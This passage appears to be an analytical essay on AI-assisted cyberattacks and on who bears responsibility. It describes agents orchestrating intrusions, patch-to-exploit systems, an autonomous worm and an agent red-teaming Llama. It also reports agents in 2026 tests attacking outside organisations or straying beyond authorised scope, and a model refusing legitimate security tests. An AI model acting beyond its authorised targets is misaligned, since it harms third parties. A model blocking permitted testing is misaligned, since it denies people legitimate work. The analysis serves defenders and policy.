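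The sceptic could answer that ordering is often mechanical. Ten steps have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but only one works if each step needs the result of the one before. CHECKMATE uses a conventional planning algorithm to list the tools that could work at each point, and few people would call that invention. This answer is convincing when each result leaves only one sensible next move, but much less so when many moves look reasonable and the agent has to judge which are worth pursuing, as it probably had to on Zero Energy.

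Selecting and ordering methods well can therefore take great skill without producing a new technique. Human penetration testers do this routinely. Even if the sceptic is right that the agent discovered no new technique, the agent may still have contributed a lot. Researchers can estimate a model's contribution by giving different models the same material and comparing the results. In the Windows tests, every model had the same files and tools, but only Mythos Preview built a complete exploit.

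## Whether an attack must be new to be dangerous

Security professionals have known most of the methods in a published catalogue for years, which may seem a good reason not to worry much about an agent that relies on one. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with a catalogue only recombines known methods.
2. Defenders know those methods too.
3. Defenders can block the methods they know.
4. Therefore, the agent adds little danger.

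This argument from familiarity is partly right, since most attackers who use AI keep to familiar methods. But defenders often fail to block methods they could block. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that an attack's danger comes from its methods and hardly from how quickly, often or well the attacker uses them.

### Old methods and new flaws

AI-assisted attackers seem to mostly recombine known techniques. The evidence comes from a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, a US telecoms company. For the 2026 edition, Verizon and Anthropic classified what malicious users had asked Anthropic's models to do. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

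However, a catalogue of old flaws may also help an agent find new ones. The Next Web reports that Chinese attackers gave a model more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun had collected between 2010 and 2016. Owners have probably fixed most of those flaws by now, but the attackers wanted the model to examine code as an experienced researcher would. According to The Next Web, the cases steered it towards logical errors it would otherwise have missed.

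Attackers may already have used AI to invent new attacks. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that the company believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

### Knowing a method without blocking it

Defenders as a profession know the published attack methods, but any one organisation may not have kept up. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double that of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Each organisation has to work out which of these affect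 its systems, then test and install the fixes. Tenable, a security company, finds that organisations are taking longer to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

Attackers benefit from the delay. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Verizon study, reports that about 31% of breaches began with a known software vulnerability. Such vulnerabilities were the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years, ahead of stolen passwords.

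Many familiar methods also have no patch. Once inside, intruders usually try to gain more rights. In 83% of the incidents where they did so, they exploited no vulnerability, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. They relied on weaknesses such as careless settings, excessive permissions and misused passwords. Defenders have known about these for decades, but each organisation has to find and correct its own.

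### Breadth and risk in 832 banned accounts

Even if defenders blocked most known methods, an attacker could become more dangerous by making better use of the rest. Guru and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. They then gave each account a risk score out of 100:

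risk = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Vulnerability here means how much the model could help cause the harm, and whether the user accessed the model through an interface that can automate actions. Impact covers actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. This formula adds them, so a user who has built working malware but has no known victim might score 30 + 30 + 0 = 60. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that they would notice such people early. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

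The median account used AI for 16 techniques, and accounts that used more were not much riskier. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, which means the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

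Accounts that used AI inside a network the attacker had already entered tended to score higher. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one machine to another averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

### GTG-1002

An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

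Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to orchestration, or linking an attack's stages into one operation. The group connected Claude Code to open-source penetration-testing tools. The agent mapped networks, exploited a flaw in a public server, collected login details and used them to reach other systems. It decided what to try next without waiting for an operator. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. MITRE's entry for the campaign lists its steps under standard techniques, such as listing user accounts to find those with the most privileges.

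Orchestration can make familiar techniques more dangerous. A stolen password is useful only if the attacker tries it on the right machine before somebody changes it. A human team has to read the results of each step and agree on the next, and it can do this for only a few victims at a time. An agent can continue immediately, and an attacker can run many agents. In the harm formula from Murray and colleagues, orchestration increases the number of attempts per attacker and the chance of completing each one, even if no single technique works better than before. Defenders can still stop a long attack by blocking a single essential step.

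Anthropic's risk score gives more points for interfaces that can automate actions, so an autonomous attack will score highly partly because Anthropic considers automation dangerous. This effect may be small, since accounts that used only the chat interface had much the same risk profiles as accounts that used only coding tools. Still, GTG-1002's successful break-ins are better evidence of danger than its score, although they are a single case.

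The choice of accounts is another weakness. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample leaves out attackers Anthropic missed and those who used other companies' models. It also leaves out harmless users, and a correlation usually looks weaker when a sample covers only part of the range. The count of techniques includes only what people asked Claude to help with, so someone with few recorded techniques may have known many others.

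Claude graded the users' technical skill, which is a reason to distrust that part of the score. When Guru and colleagues removed it, the ranking hardly changed. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 832 accounts was 0.96. The other parts of the score still depend on Anthropic's classifiers and investigators. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise from 33% to 56%.

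### An attacker that reads patches

Google has reported similar developments among attackers who use other models. The most discussed finding in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a system called exploit_agent, which investigators found on a server its operators had left exposed. Otto (2026) describes how it works in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Several agents, running on leading commercial models and local ones, compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. They infer what the flaw was, draft an exploit and run it without supervision.

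Turning a security patch into an exploit is derivation, which falls between replay and invention. The attackers learned about the flaw from the fix, so publishing a patch protects those who install it and puts everyone else at greater risk. This weakens the argument from familiarity, which implies that the attack should be less worrying because defenders already know about the flaw and can fix it. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), Google's analysts think attackers may find working from patches more efficient than looking for zero-days, because a patch gives a model a limited amount of material to search.

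Otto describes the operation as the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, but he quotes Google as referring only to automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The server also held data stolen from victims, alongside scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server. Some victims may therefore have lost their data to more ordinary methods. A comment in the configuration file described the system as a pilot.

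Other attackers have adopted public tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists five open-source attack frameworks that Google has seen in use. They include CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI, which both did much better when Liwei Yu and colleagues gave them a store of verified exploits. The FBI has warned about another, ARTEX, which attackers have used since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. These frameworks can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adapt to the target's response.

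An earlier case is closer to the experiments in which agents used catalogues. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes attackers who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some instruction files. The agents followed ready-made playbooks for scanning and for stealing credentials, and dealt with technical problems by themselves. They took thousands of credentials in under six hours. Nobody has tested how the same agents would have done without the playbooks.

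Google's analysts see nothing new in how these intrusions work, but regard their speed and scale as the new problem for defenders. Working at that speed leaves behind a lot of network traffic and traces of code, which makes the frameworks easier to detect. The analysts expect later versions to be stealthier.

Many AI-written exploits also fail. After software makers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found that fake AI-written exploits had become common for prominent vulnerabilities. Peterson's team at VulnCheck, a security company, rejects public code collections most often because they contain no exploit code. This material wastes the time of defenders who check it and of AI agents that retrieve it untested.

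### The evidence that new flaws matter

A zero-day can defeat an organisation that installs every fix on the day it comes out. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. If AI is helping attackers find new flaws, the worst attacks would be the unfamiliar ones, which would be another reason not to judge an attack's danger by its familiarity.

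One month's count is weak evidence of a trend. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives zero-day totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, which show no steady rise. Markovic gives an average of 11 a month for 2026, from data that run to August. If that average includes August, the other seven months averaged (11 × 8 − 22) / 7 ≈ 9, only slightly more than the monthly average for 2025. The counts also do not show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI.

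Google's analysts suggest that flaws with existing patches account for most of the growth in exploitation. Their totals are less clear about this. They recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in the whole of 2025. If those totals include the zero-days, a rough calculation is possible:

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
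| Zero-days | about 7.5 | about 11 |
| Already public | about 3 | about 6.6 |

Exploitation of public flaws doubled, but zero-days rose by about as many per month and remained the larger group.

VulnCheck's figures are very different. Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports that only 23% of newly exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. VulnCheck's list is much longer, with 495 flaws in six months, and a third of them were in software for managing websites, especially WordPress plug-ins. So how important zero-days appear depends on which flaws analysts count. Neither list shows how many victims each flaw had, and an attacker may use a zero-day quietly against a handful of targets while thousands of organisations are attacked through one old flaw.

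### Why so few published flaws lead to attacks

The 495 newly exploited flaws equal about 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity found almost the same rate, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), among flaws researchers discovered with AI. He concludes that AI's effect so far has been real but modest, and that the warnings have gone beyond the evidence. These figures support the argument from familiarity, since publishing a flaw usually leads to no known attack.

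However, the share fell because researchers published 45% more flaws than in the previous six months, while attackers exploited 10% more. The number exploited still matters to victims, however small a share it represents. Evidence of exploitation also tends to arrive late, sometimes years after a flaw is published, and VulnCheck's data end in June, before the ARTEX attacks that the FBI describes.

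The share may also be low partly because writing a reliable exploit has taken skilled people a long time, so attackers chose only the most promising flaws. A system that drafts exploits by itself could remove that limit, though the figures do not yet show this.

Defenders can use the same public knowledge to decide what to fix first. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of exploited flaws so that security teams can deal with them immediately. Such a list probably helps defenders more than attackers, who can learn from each other which flaws are worth using. The noisy frameworks also produce plenty of activity that detection rules based on ATT&CK can find.

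### Slow and fast patchers

How dangerous a familiar method is depends largely on how long the target stays open to it. Suppose that once an exploit for a flaw exists, an organisation that has not installed the fix has a 1% chance each day of being successfully attacked. Its chance of at least one successful attack over *n* days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, by the same formula as for repeated attempts.

The table compares three organisations, using invented figures. In the last column, the number of attackers doubles and the daily chance rises to 2%.

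| Time taken to install the fix | Exploit ready on day 20 | Exploit ready on day 1 | Day 1 and twice the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 14 days | 0% | 12% | 23% |
| 60 days | 33% | 45% | 70% |

Faster exploits make the greatest difference to the organisation that takes two weeks to patch. It used to finish before anyone could attack, but now has nearly a one-in-eight chance of a break-in from this flaw alone. The slowest organisation was already in danger, and suffers most from the increase in attackers. All of these attacks use a flaw that defenders already know about.

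Attackers have exploited real flaws quickly enough for such differences to matter. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more within seven. CISA now tells US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. An agency that met this deadline would probably have escaped most of those groups, while one that patched monthly would have been exposed to all six.

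Defenders usually have more time. In VulnCheck's data, the median delay between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200. Attackers therefore seem to have become faster mainly at exploiting flaws that they would previously have reached much later, which is another problem for organisations that take months to install fixes.

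Two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software showed the limits of fast patching. Attackers exploited them as zero-days in late August, before a fix was available. After disclosure, researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. A campaign that began four days after disclosure, and probably relied on AI-written exploits, hit hundreds of organisations. In one, according to Riley, the intruder went from a foothold to control of the whole network within minutes.

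A customer who installed the fix within three days could have avoided that campaign but not the earlier attacks. For organisations that patch this quickly, new flaws make up more of the remaining danger, as do excessive permissions and reused passwords. Attackers have exploited those two weaknesses for decades, and an agent can use them as soon as it gets in. Limiting what each account can reach would slow an intruder whether the first step of the attack was new or old.

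## Who can be responsible for an attack built from known methods

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company through a flaw whose fix had been available for two months. A researcher had published the method, and volunteers had turned it into a module for a public exploit collection. One firm trained the model, and a programmer elsewhere built the harness. A criminal picked the target, and the company had put off installing the fix. All of them contributed to the break-in, but hardly anyone would call them all guilty.

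"Responsible" has at least four meanings here. People are causally responsible for a harm if their actions helped cause it, and morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. They can also be responsible for duties that come with a role, such as a network manager's duty to install fixes, which apply before anything goes wrong. People who are legally liable may face punishment or have to pay compensation.

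Honoré (2005) writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee did at work, because the law places that risk on employers, while someone who causes harm by lawful conduct may owe nothing. Duties also affect which causes we single out. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) describes an oil company executive who contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig. If the executive neglected a duty, we may still be right to name that neglect as one of the most important causes.

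### The conditions for blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three usual conditions for holding someone morally responsible. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, which normally means some control over it. They must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences. They must have been free to choose.

People are free to choose only if they have a reasonable alternative, though it need not be pleasant. Thompson uses Aristotle's example of a sea captain who has to throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, and we can judge it against the options that were realistically available.

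Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes one dispute over whether people must realise that their conduct is wrong or need only be capable of realising it. Thompson takes a fairly strict view of officials. He argues that they cannot plead ignorance if they avoided finding out or were careless, and that they can be blamed for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

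By that standard, almost everyone who publishes attack knowledge can foresee misuse. They know that criminals read public material, even if they cannot predict which hospital or bank a criminal will attack. The CVE Program admits as much about its own list. If foreseeing misuse were enough for blame, we would have to blame the people who run the list as well as those who post working exploits for fun. They differ mainly in their alternatives. Without the CVE list, defenders would struggle to tell whether two reports concerned the same flaw, whereas someone who posts an exploit for fun could usually wait a month without much harm to anybody.

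### When someone else makes the final choice

The publisher of an exploit might reply that the attacker alone decided to attack. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic version of this reply in *Causation in the Law*. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes their rule that a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, if the second intends to exploit the situation and is not acting with the first. The House of Lords relied on this rule in a case where a man had injected himself with a drug that the defendant supplied. Because the man chose to inject it, the court did not treat the defendant as having caused him to do so.

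Honoré also argues that without some such limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible. Responsibility for failures and crimes would be shared in the same way.

Under this rule, a criminal who freely decides to use a public exploit breaks the causal chain between everyone who made the exploit available and the harm. But courts have not followed the rule consistently. For example, when a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage by mistake, the officer has acted freely enough to be liable for negligence, but the shot does not break the chain between the suspect and the death.

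The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a sliding scale instead. The more predictable the second person's act is, the less it breaks the connection between the first person and the harm. Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person pushed the second to act. If a slight push was enough, the second person is mostly responsible for the act.

These two considerations conflict for an attack catalogue. Criminals' use of public exploits is entirely predictable, which counts against the publisher. But an exploit gives very little push to a gang that already plans to extort money, because it supplies only the means. The push may be greater for newcomers who attack only because the tools have made it easy.

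Responsibility also depends on intention. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that courts seldom treat a consequence as too remote if the defendant intended it, however unlikely the route. A person who posts an exploit hoping that others will use it against hospitals therefore cannot use the attackers' free choice as a defence. Criminal law also has separate rules for people who help or encourage a crime, so a helper can be liable even when the causal chain is broken.

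Another legal test, the "adequate cause" theory long orthodox in German civil law, is close to a measurement of uplift. Under it, an act causes a harm only if it significantly raises the probability of that harm. In Honoré's example, a person wrongfully blocks a path, and a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal and falls in. Blocking the path raises the chance of drowning. But if someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes, the delay does not noticeably raise the chance of dying in a crash.

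The theory has the same weakness as uplift, in that its answer depends on what we count as already known or available. It also doesn't remove the problem of later choices. If a passer-by throws the walker into the canal, most people would blame the passer-by, even though the walker would have been safe on the usual path. So evidence that a catalogue greatly increases attackers' success would strengthen the case against its publisher but not settle it.

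### From the attacker to the owner

The attacker meets every condition for blame. People who tell an agent to steal data from a target can be blamed even if they don't know which techniques it will use, just as someone who hires a burglar can be blamed without knowing which window the burglar will break.

Harness builders have more control than anyone except the attacker. They choose the model, the reference material, the tools and the rules, and they can make the harness block commands aimed outside an authorised network. Their work may also contribute more to an attack than the exploits do, as TermiAgent's memory method seems to have done. But how much a component contributes to an attack is a poor measure of its builder's blame, because a good memory method is useful for any long task, while an exploit that takes over a machine has few uses outside attacks and security testing.

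The publisher of a complete attack framework may learn more about its users after release. Attackers have used several public frameworks in real intrusions. A developer who knows this and adds a more powerful feature can no longer claim that misuse was only a theoretical risk. Developers can take some precautions. Rapid7, for example, left the functions that act on targets off by default. This should prevent some accidents, but it barely slows an attacker, who can change the setting.

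Compilers of catalogues have a better case, especially when the catalogue describes behaviour without giving code. An ATT&CK entry leaves the attacker with most of the work, and removing it would deprive defenders of a shared vocabulary. People who compile working exploits have more to justify. They choose when to add a module, so they can wait until owners have had time to install a fix. Waiting is less useful if attackers already have the exploit, because it then mainly keeps defenders from testing their own systems.

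Developers of closed models can still refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts after release, so their duties continue for as long as they run the model. They can also choose who gets access. According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos to about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer infrastructure, then announced in June that it would add 150 more. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued for wider distribution so that more people could use such technology to fix flaws. *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Pinto, 2026) reports that Lie's colleague Nicolas Papernot wants universities to investigate models for cybersecurity threats before the public gets them.

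Refusals can also hinder legitimate security testing. The security firm Dreadnode built an agent that tests language models by attacking them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the model running the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because it classified them as harmful, so the researchers used an open-weight model, Kimi 2.5. If a closed model refuses too much, honest testers and attackers may both switch to open-weight models, where the closed model's developer can't monitor them.

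Developers cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can ban people from using a model they have already downloaded. Most of the developer's responsibility therefore falls at the moment of release, when the consequences are hardest to predict.

Experts disagreed about those consequences during 2026. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Claude Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, later argued that an open release of Mythos would have been more or less fine. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model he considered comparable, had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of change. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by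 his argument but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

This disagreement matters less for blame than it might seem. Lambert had always expected a clear increase in incidents, so both sides foresaw some harm and differed over how much. Honoré notes that, on some views of the law, people who are at fault bear the risk that a foreseeable type of harm turns out larger than anyone could have predicted. But a developer is at fault for releasing a model only if it should have judged the likely harm too great to be justified by the benefits, including testing of the kind Dreadnode did.

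Attackers are still responsible when owners leave known flaws unpatched, just as a burglar is still responsible when the door was unlocked. In civil law, however, an injured person's carelessness can reduce or rule out compensation. Owners may also have some responsibility to other people, because an intruder can use one machine to attack the next. Papernot makes this point in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, where he urges IT staff to fix insecure settings and users to install updates.

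Some owners could reasonably have done much more than others to prevent an attack. A bank with a security team has little excuse for leaving a flaw unpatched two months after a fix is released. A small clinic may not know that it runs the affected program. No customer could have patched the PaperCut flaws before a fix existed. Honoré mentions a proposal to place responsibility on whoever can avoid the loss at the lowest cost. For a flaw in widely used software, that will often be the maker, who can correct the mistake once instead of leaving thousands of customers to deal with it.

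### "It was already public"

People who publish attack collections often say that they have revealed nothing new. This defence is strong for a single fact. If a software maker has announced that a certain version has a flaw, repeating the announcement tells attackers almost nothing. Even the original announcement may not help them much, since the agents that Zhuocheng Yu and colleagues gave only a vulnerability's identifier usually failed.

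The publisher's defence weakens the more work they add to the known methods. Many public exploits do not work, so checking them and publishing the results adds something valuable, as the gains from Liwei Yu and colleagues' verified store suggest. Organising the material lets an agent go straight to the right entry. Turning it into ready-to-run tools removes the step at which many agents fail.

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the Dreadnode paper, makes a more careful version of the defence. He told Help Net Security that the techniques are already public and that the agent changes access and scale. In a case study, one operator described goals in ordinary language, and the agent carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. Its success rate was 85%, though against a mid-sized model from 2025. Attacks on a language model differ from attacks on a network, but the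 same reasoning applies to both. By granting that the agent changes access and scale, Dheekonda concedes much of the defence, because more people making more attempts means more harm even if every technique is old.

A related excuse is that somebody else would have published the material anyway. Thompson objects that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. Suppose three public collections contain the same exploit, and an agent succeeds 40% of the time with any one of them and 10% of the time with none. Taking down one collection would leave the success rate at 40%, so each publisher can truthfully claim to have added no uplift, even though the three together raise the rate by 30 percentage points.

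The legal scholar Honoré describes two hunters who shoot a third person at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Neither shot was necessary for the death, but both hunters are clearly responsible. One way to explain this is to count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. By this test, if an agent ran the exploit from the first collection, that collection contributed to the attack, even though the other two would have worked as well.

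Someone deciding whether to publish can still take into account that other copies exist. Withholding a fourth copy would probably prevent no attacks, and it might deprive some defender of a better explanation. Thompson's objection is also weaker here than in the organisations he had in mind. If every publisher had a good reason to publish, it isn't absurd that none of them deserves blame. The objection is much stronger against three publishers who had no good reason and each used the other two as an excuse.

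The usual good reason for publishing attack methods is that defenders need them too. Defenders have to know which flaws attackers can use, and a working exploit proves that a system is vulnerable. Dheekonda thinks the larger risk for organisations is that adversaries will probe their systems before the organisations do. Removing a public collection might also hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can share exploits in private, while many small organisations depend on what is public.

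However, the need for this knowledge does not justify publishing it in every form. A harmless check is often enough to find out whether a server needs a fix, and a full exploit is useful mainly to testers who want to see how far an intruder could get. Dheekonda's team published Llama Scout's harmful answers word for word, including malicious code, without first coordinating with Meta. Dheekonda said the work was primarily for awareness and research demonstration. The team could probably have served that purpose by publishing a summary of the answers and sending Meta the full versions privately.

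### The worm researchers' decision to publish

Guan and colleagues faced a harder choice about what to publish in June 2026. Their worm used only published flaws and common mistakes, but the finding that a small, free model could drive it was new. They published the finding and withheld much of what others would need to reproduce it.

Guan and colleagues withheld the source code, the tools, the name of the model and the way the agent organises its reasoning. To limit the worm, they had given it no means of hiding, though stealth would have made it a more realistic threat. Before publication they consulted several university offices. They also told Canadian government bodies about the work and asked them how to release the results without helping attackers. They invited other governments to contact them.

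They plan to let vetted researchers apply to use the code for defensive work, under agreed conditions. They and the university were still setting up this process when the paper came out. They promised to make the test network public so that others could try out defences on it.

When researchers find an ordinary vulnerability, they can tell the software's maker first and give it time to prepare a fix. Researchers could not do this for the worm, because it selects from many flaws and runs on a model that no company can withdraw. Warning governments was a sensible substitute, but a government cannot issue a patch for a method of attack.

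The researchers' argument for publication runs roughly as follows:

1. Criminals and hostile states are probably working on similar worms.
2. Defenders cannot prepare for a threat that they wrongly dismiss.
3. The published version leaves out what would help attackers most.
4. Therefore, the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks.

Guan and colleagues go further in their list of questions and answers, where they write that "not disclosing these findings would be unethical".

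The argument depends heavily on the first premise, for which little evidence is offered. The University of Toronto researchers believe they were the first to show that such a worm works. Experts had widely assumed that small models were too weak, and criminals may have assumed the same. If so, the paper corrected both groups, and no redaction could have prevented that, because the main finding itself helps an attacker choose what to build. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, disagrees, calling the worm "a confirmation" rather than a breakthrough. That would make publication safer but the warning less valuable.

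Other critics could object that the paper withholds too much. Without the code or the model's name, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment or find out how much the library of attack guidance contributed. The paper also appeared before peer review was complete, and vetted access was only planned, so readers had to accept a frightening result largely on trust.

Some of the publicity was also more frightening than the paper. Papernot, who led the team, told the New York Times that only "a perfectly secure system" could defend against the worm. But the team explains in its own answers that even basic segmentation, which divides a network so that machines cannot all reach each other, would substantially limit the worm's spread. Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, pointed out that AI systems are clumsy and can trigger defences, and that laboratory results usually exceed what attackers can achieve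 in practice. If publishing is meant to help defenders prepare, practical advice matters as much as the warning.

On balance, the decision seems reasonable. An attacker would still have to build the harness, which took the researchers a lot of work. Defenders and governments learned that refusals by AI companies cannot stop such a worm. The case for it would have been stronger if other researchers could have examined the code from the first day. Guan and colleagues had to design new procedures with their university. They want researchers to agree on standards for what to leave out and who gets access, drawing on biosecurity reviews of dangerous research and on coordinated disclosure.

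### Many hands

An AI attack might have so many contributors that it is impossible to say who is responsible. Thompson first described this "problem of many hands" in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. In government, so many officials contribute to decisions in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Blaming the whole organisation treats careful and careless people alike, but blaming individuals may leave most of the harm unaccounted for, because each person's mistake looks small beside the result.

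A deliberate attack has less of this problem, because one person or group intended the harm. Investigators may lack the evidence to identify the attacker, but the attacker can still be fully to blame, even if a hundred people wrote the tools. Blaming the attacker does not excuse a framework developer who ignored clear signs of misuse.

The problem of many hands is greater in the design of the tools, where one person contributes an exploit, another labels it by technique, and a third connects the collection to AI applications. Each step may be sensible, but together they let an agent go from a general goal to running code without anyone having decided that it should. In such cases, Thompson recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to say who is responsible for "AI attacks", but fairly easy to find out who allowed an agent to run exploits without human approval.

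Thompson proposes giving specific people the job of watching how a system is organised and changing it when necessary. If they neglect the job, we know whom to blame next time. They should be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledgeable, so that they notice dangerous patterns early. These requirements conflict, since people who know an organisation well usually work there or have friends who do.

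A company that maintains an exploit collection could appoint someone to review how agents use it. This would work less well for the chain of contributors, who have no common employer. Anyone can copy an open-source collection into a harness, and the reviewer would have no authority over what happens there.

### A gap when the agent chooses

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) raised a different worry, that in some cases nobody may be responsible. He starts from the usual arrangement, in which the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that does not, because each controls that part of its behaviour. A machine that learns can undermine this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a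 business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Matthias argues that we must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

He contrasts neural networks with older systems that stored their knowledge as explicit rules. People could read and correct those rules, but a neural network contains no "catalog" of what it has learned. An agent with an attack catalogue combines the two kinds of system. Its builder cannot read the knowledge in the model, but can read the whole catalogue, delete entries and decide which tools the agent may use. People therefore keep a good deal of control, even when the agent picks every step. If they connect an unpredictable model to working exploits, they have chosen its unpredictability as one of the risks.

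Someone who launches an attack on purpose is responsible for it, even if it takes a route they didn't expect, because they wanted the result. A criminal who releases a worm and then loses control of it is also responsible, at least for the kinds of damage the worm was meant to do.

The responsibility gap is more plausible when an agent does harm that nobody wanted. In the trial by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, most people with an agent strayed outside the authorised scope. For example, a tester might have permission to attack one network, but the agent also breaks into a stranger's. The tester did not intend this and may not have been able to predict it.

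But Matthias is too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for an unpredictable action. He concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. By Thompson's standard, the tester can be responsible without having foreseen that particular break-in, provided they foresaw that agents sometimes leave their authorised targets. There may be nobody to blame the first time an agent causes a new kind of harm, but once such cases are well known, anyone who runs a similar agent without precautions can reasonably expect to be held responsible for what it does.

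## Tests in 2026 that reached real systems

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents trying to pass its security tests had attacked organisations outside the test. The tests measured how well new models could break into computer systems, and none of the three had intended to attack anyone.

OpenAI tried and failed to keep its agents off the internet, while AISI deliberately gave its agents open access. Anthropic told its models that they had no access, but the test networks, which the security company Irregular built, had mistakenly been left open to the internet.

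### OpenAI's evaluation and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its test on its own research systems, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. As Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExploitGym*, each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program's source code, a description of one known flaw in it, and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent must use these to write an exploit that runs its own code and captures a flag. To pass, it must use the assigned flaw, and another agent checks this by reading the record of the run. In the original experiments, the best model solved only 157 of the tasks within two hours.

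An agent therefore starts with something like a very good vulnerability report on its one target, though by default without the patch. Neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's designers mention a broader catalogue of techniques, so it is unclear whether the agents had one. Their environment included ordinary tools such as a command line, Python and a package installer.

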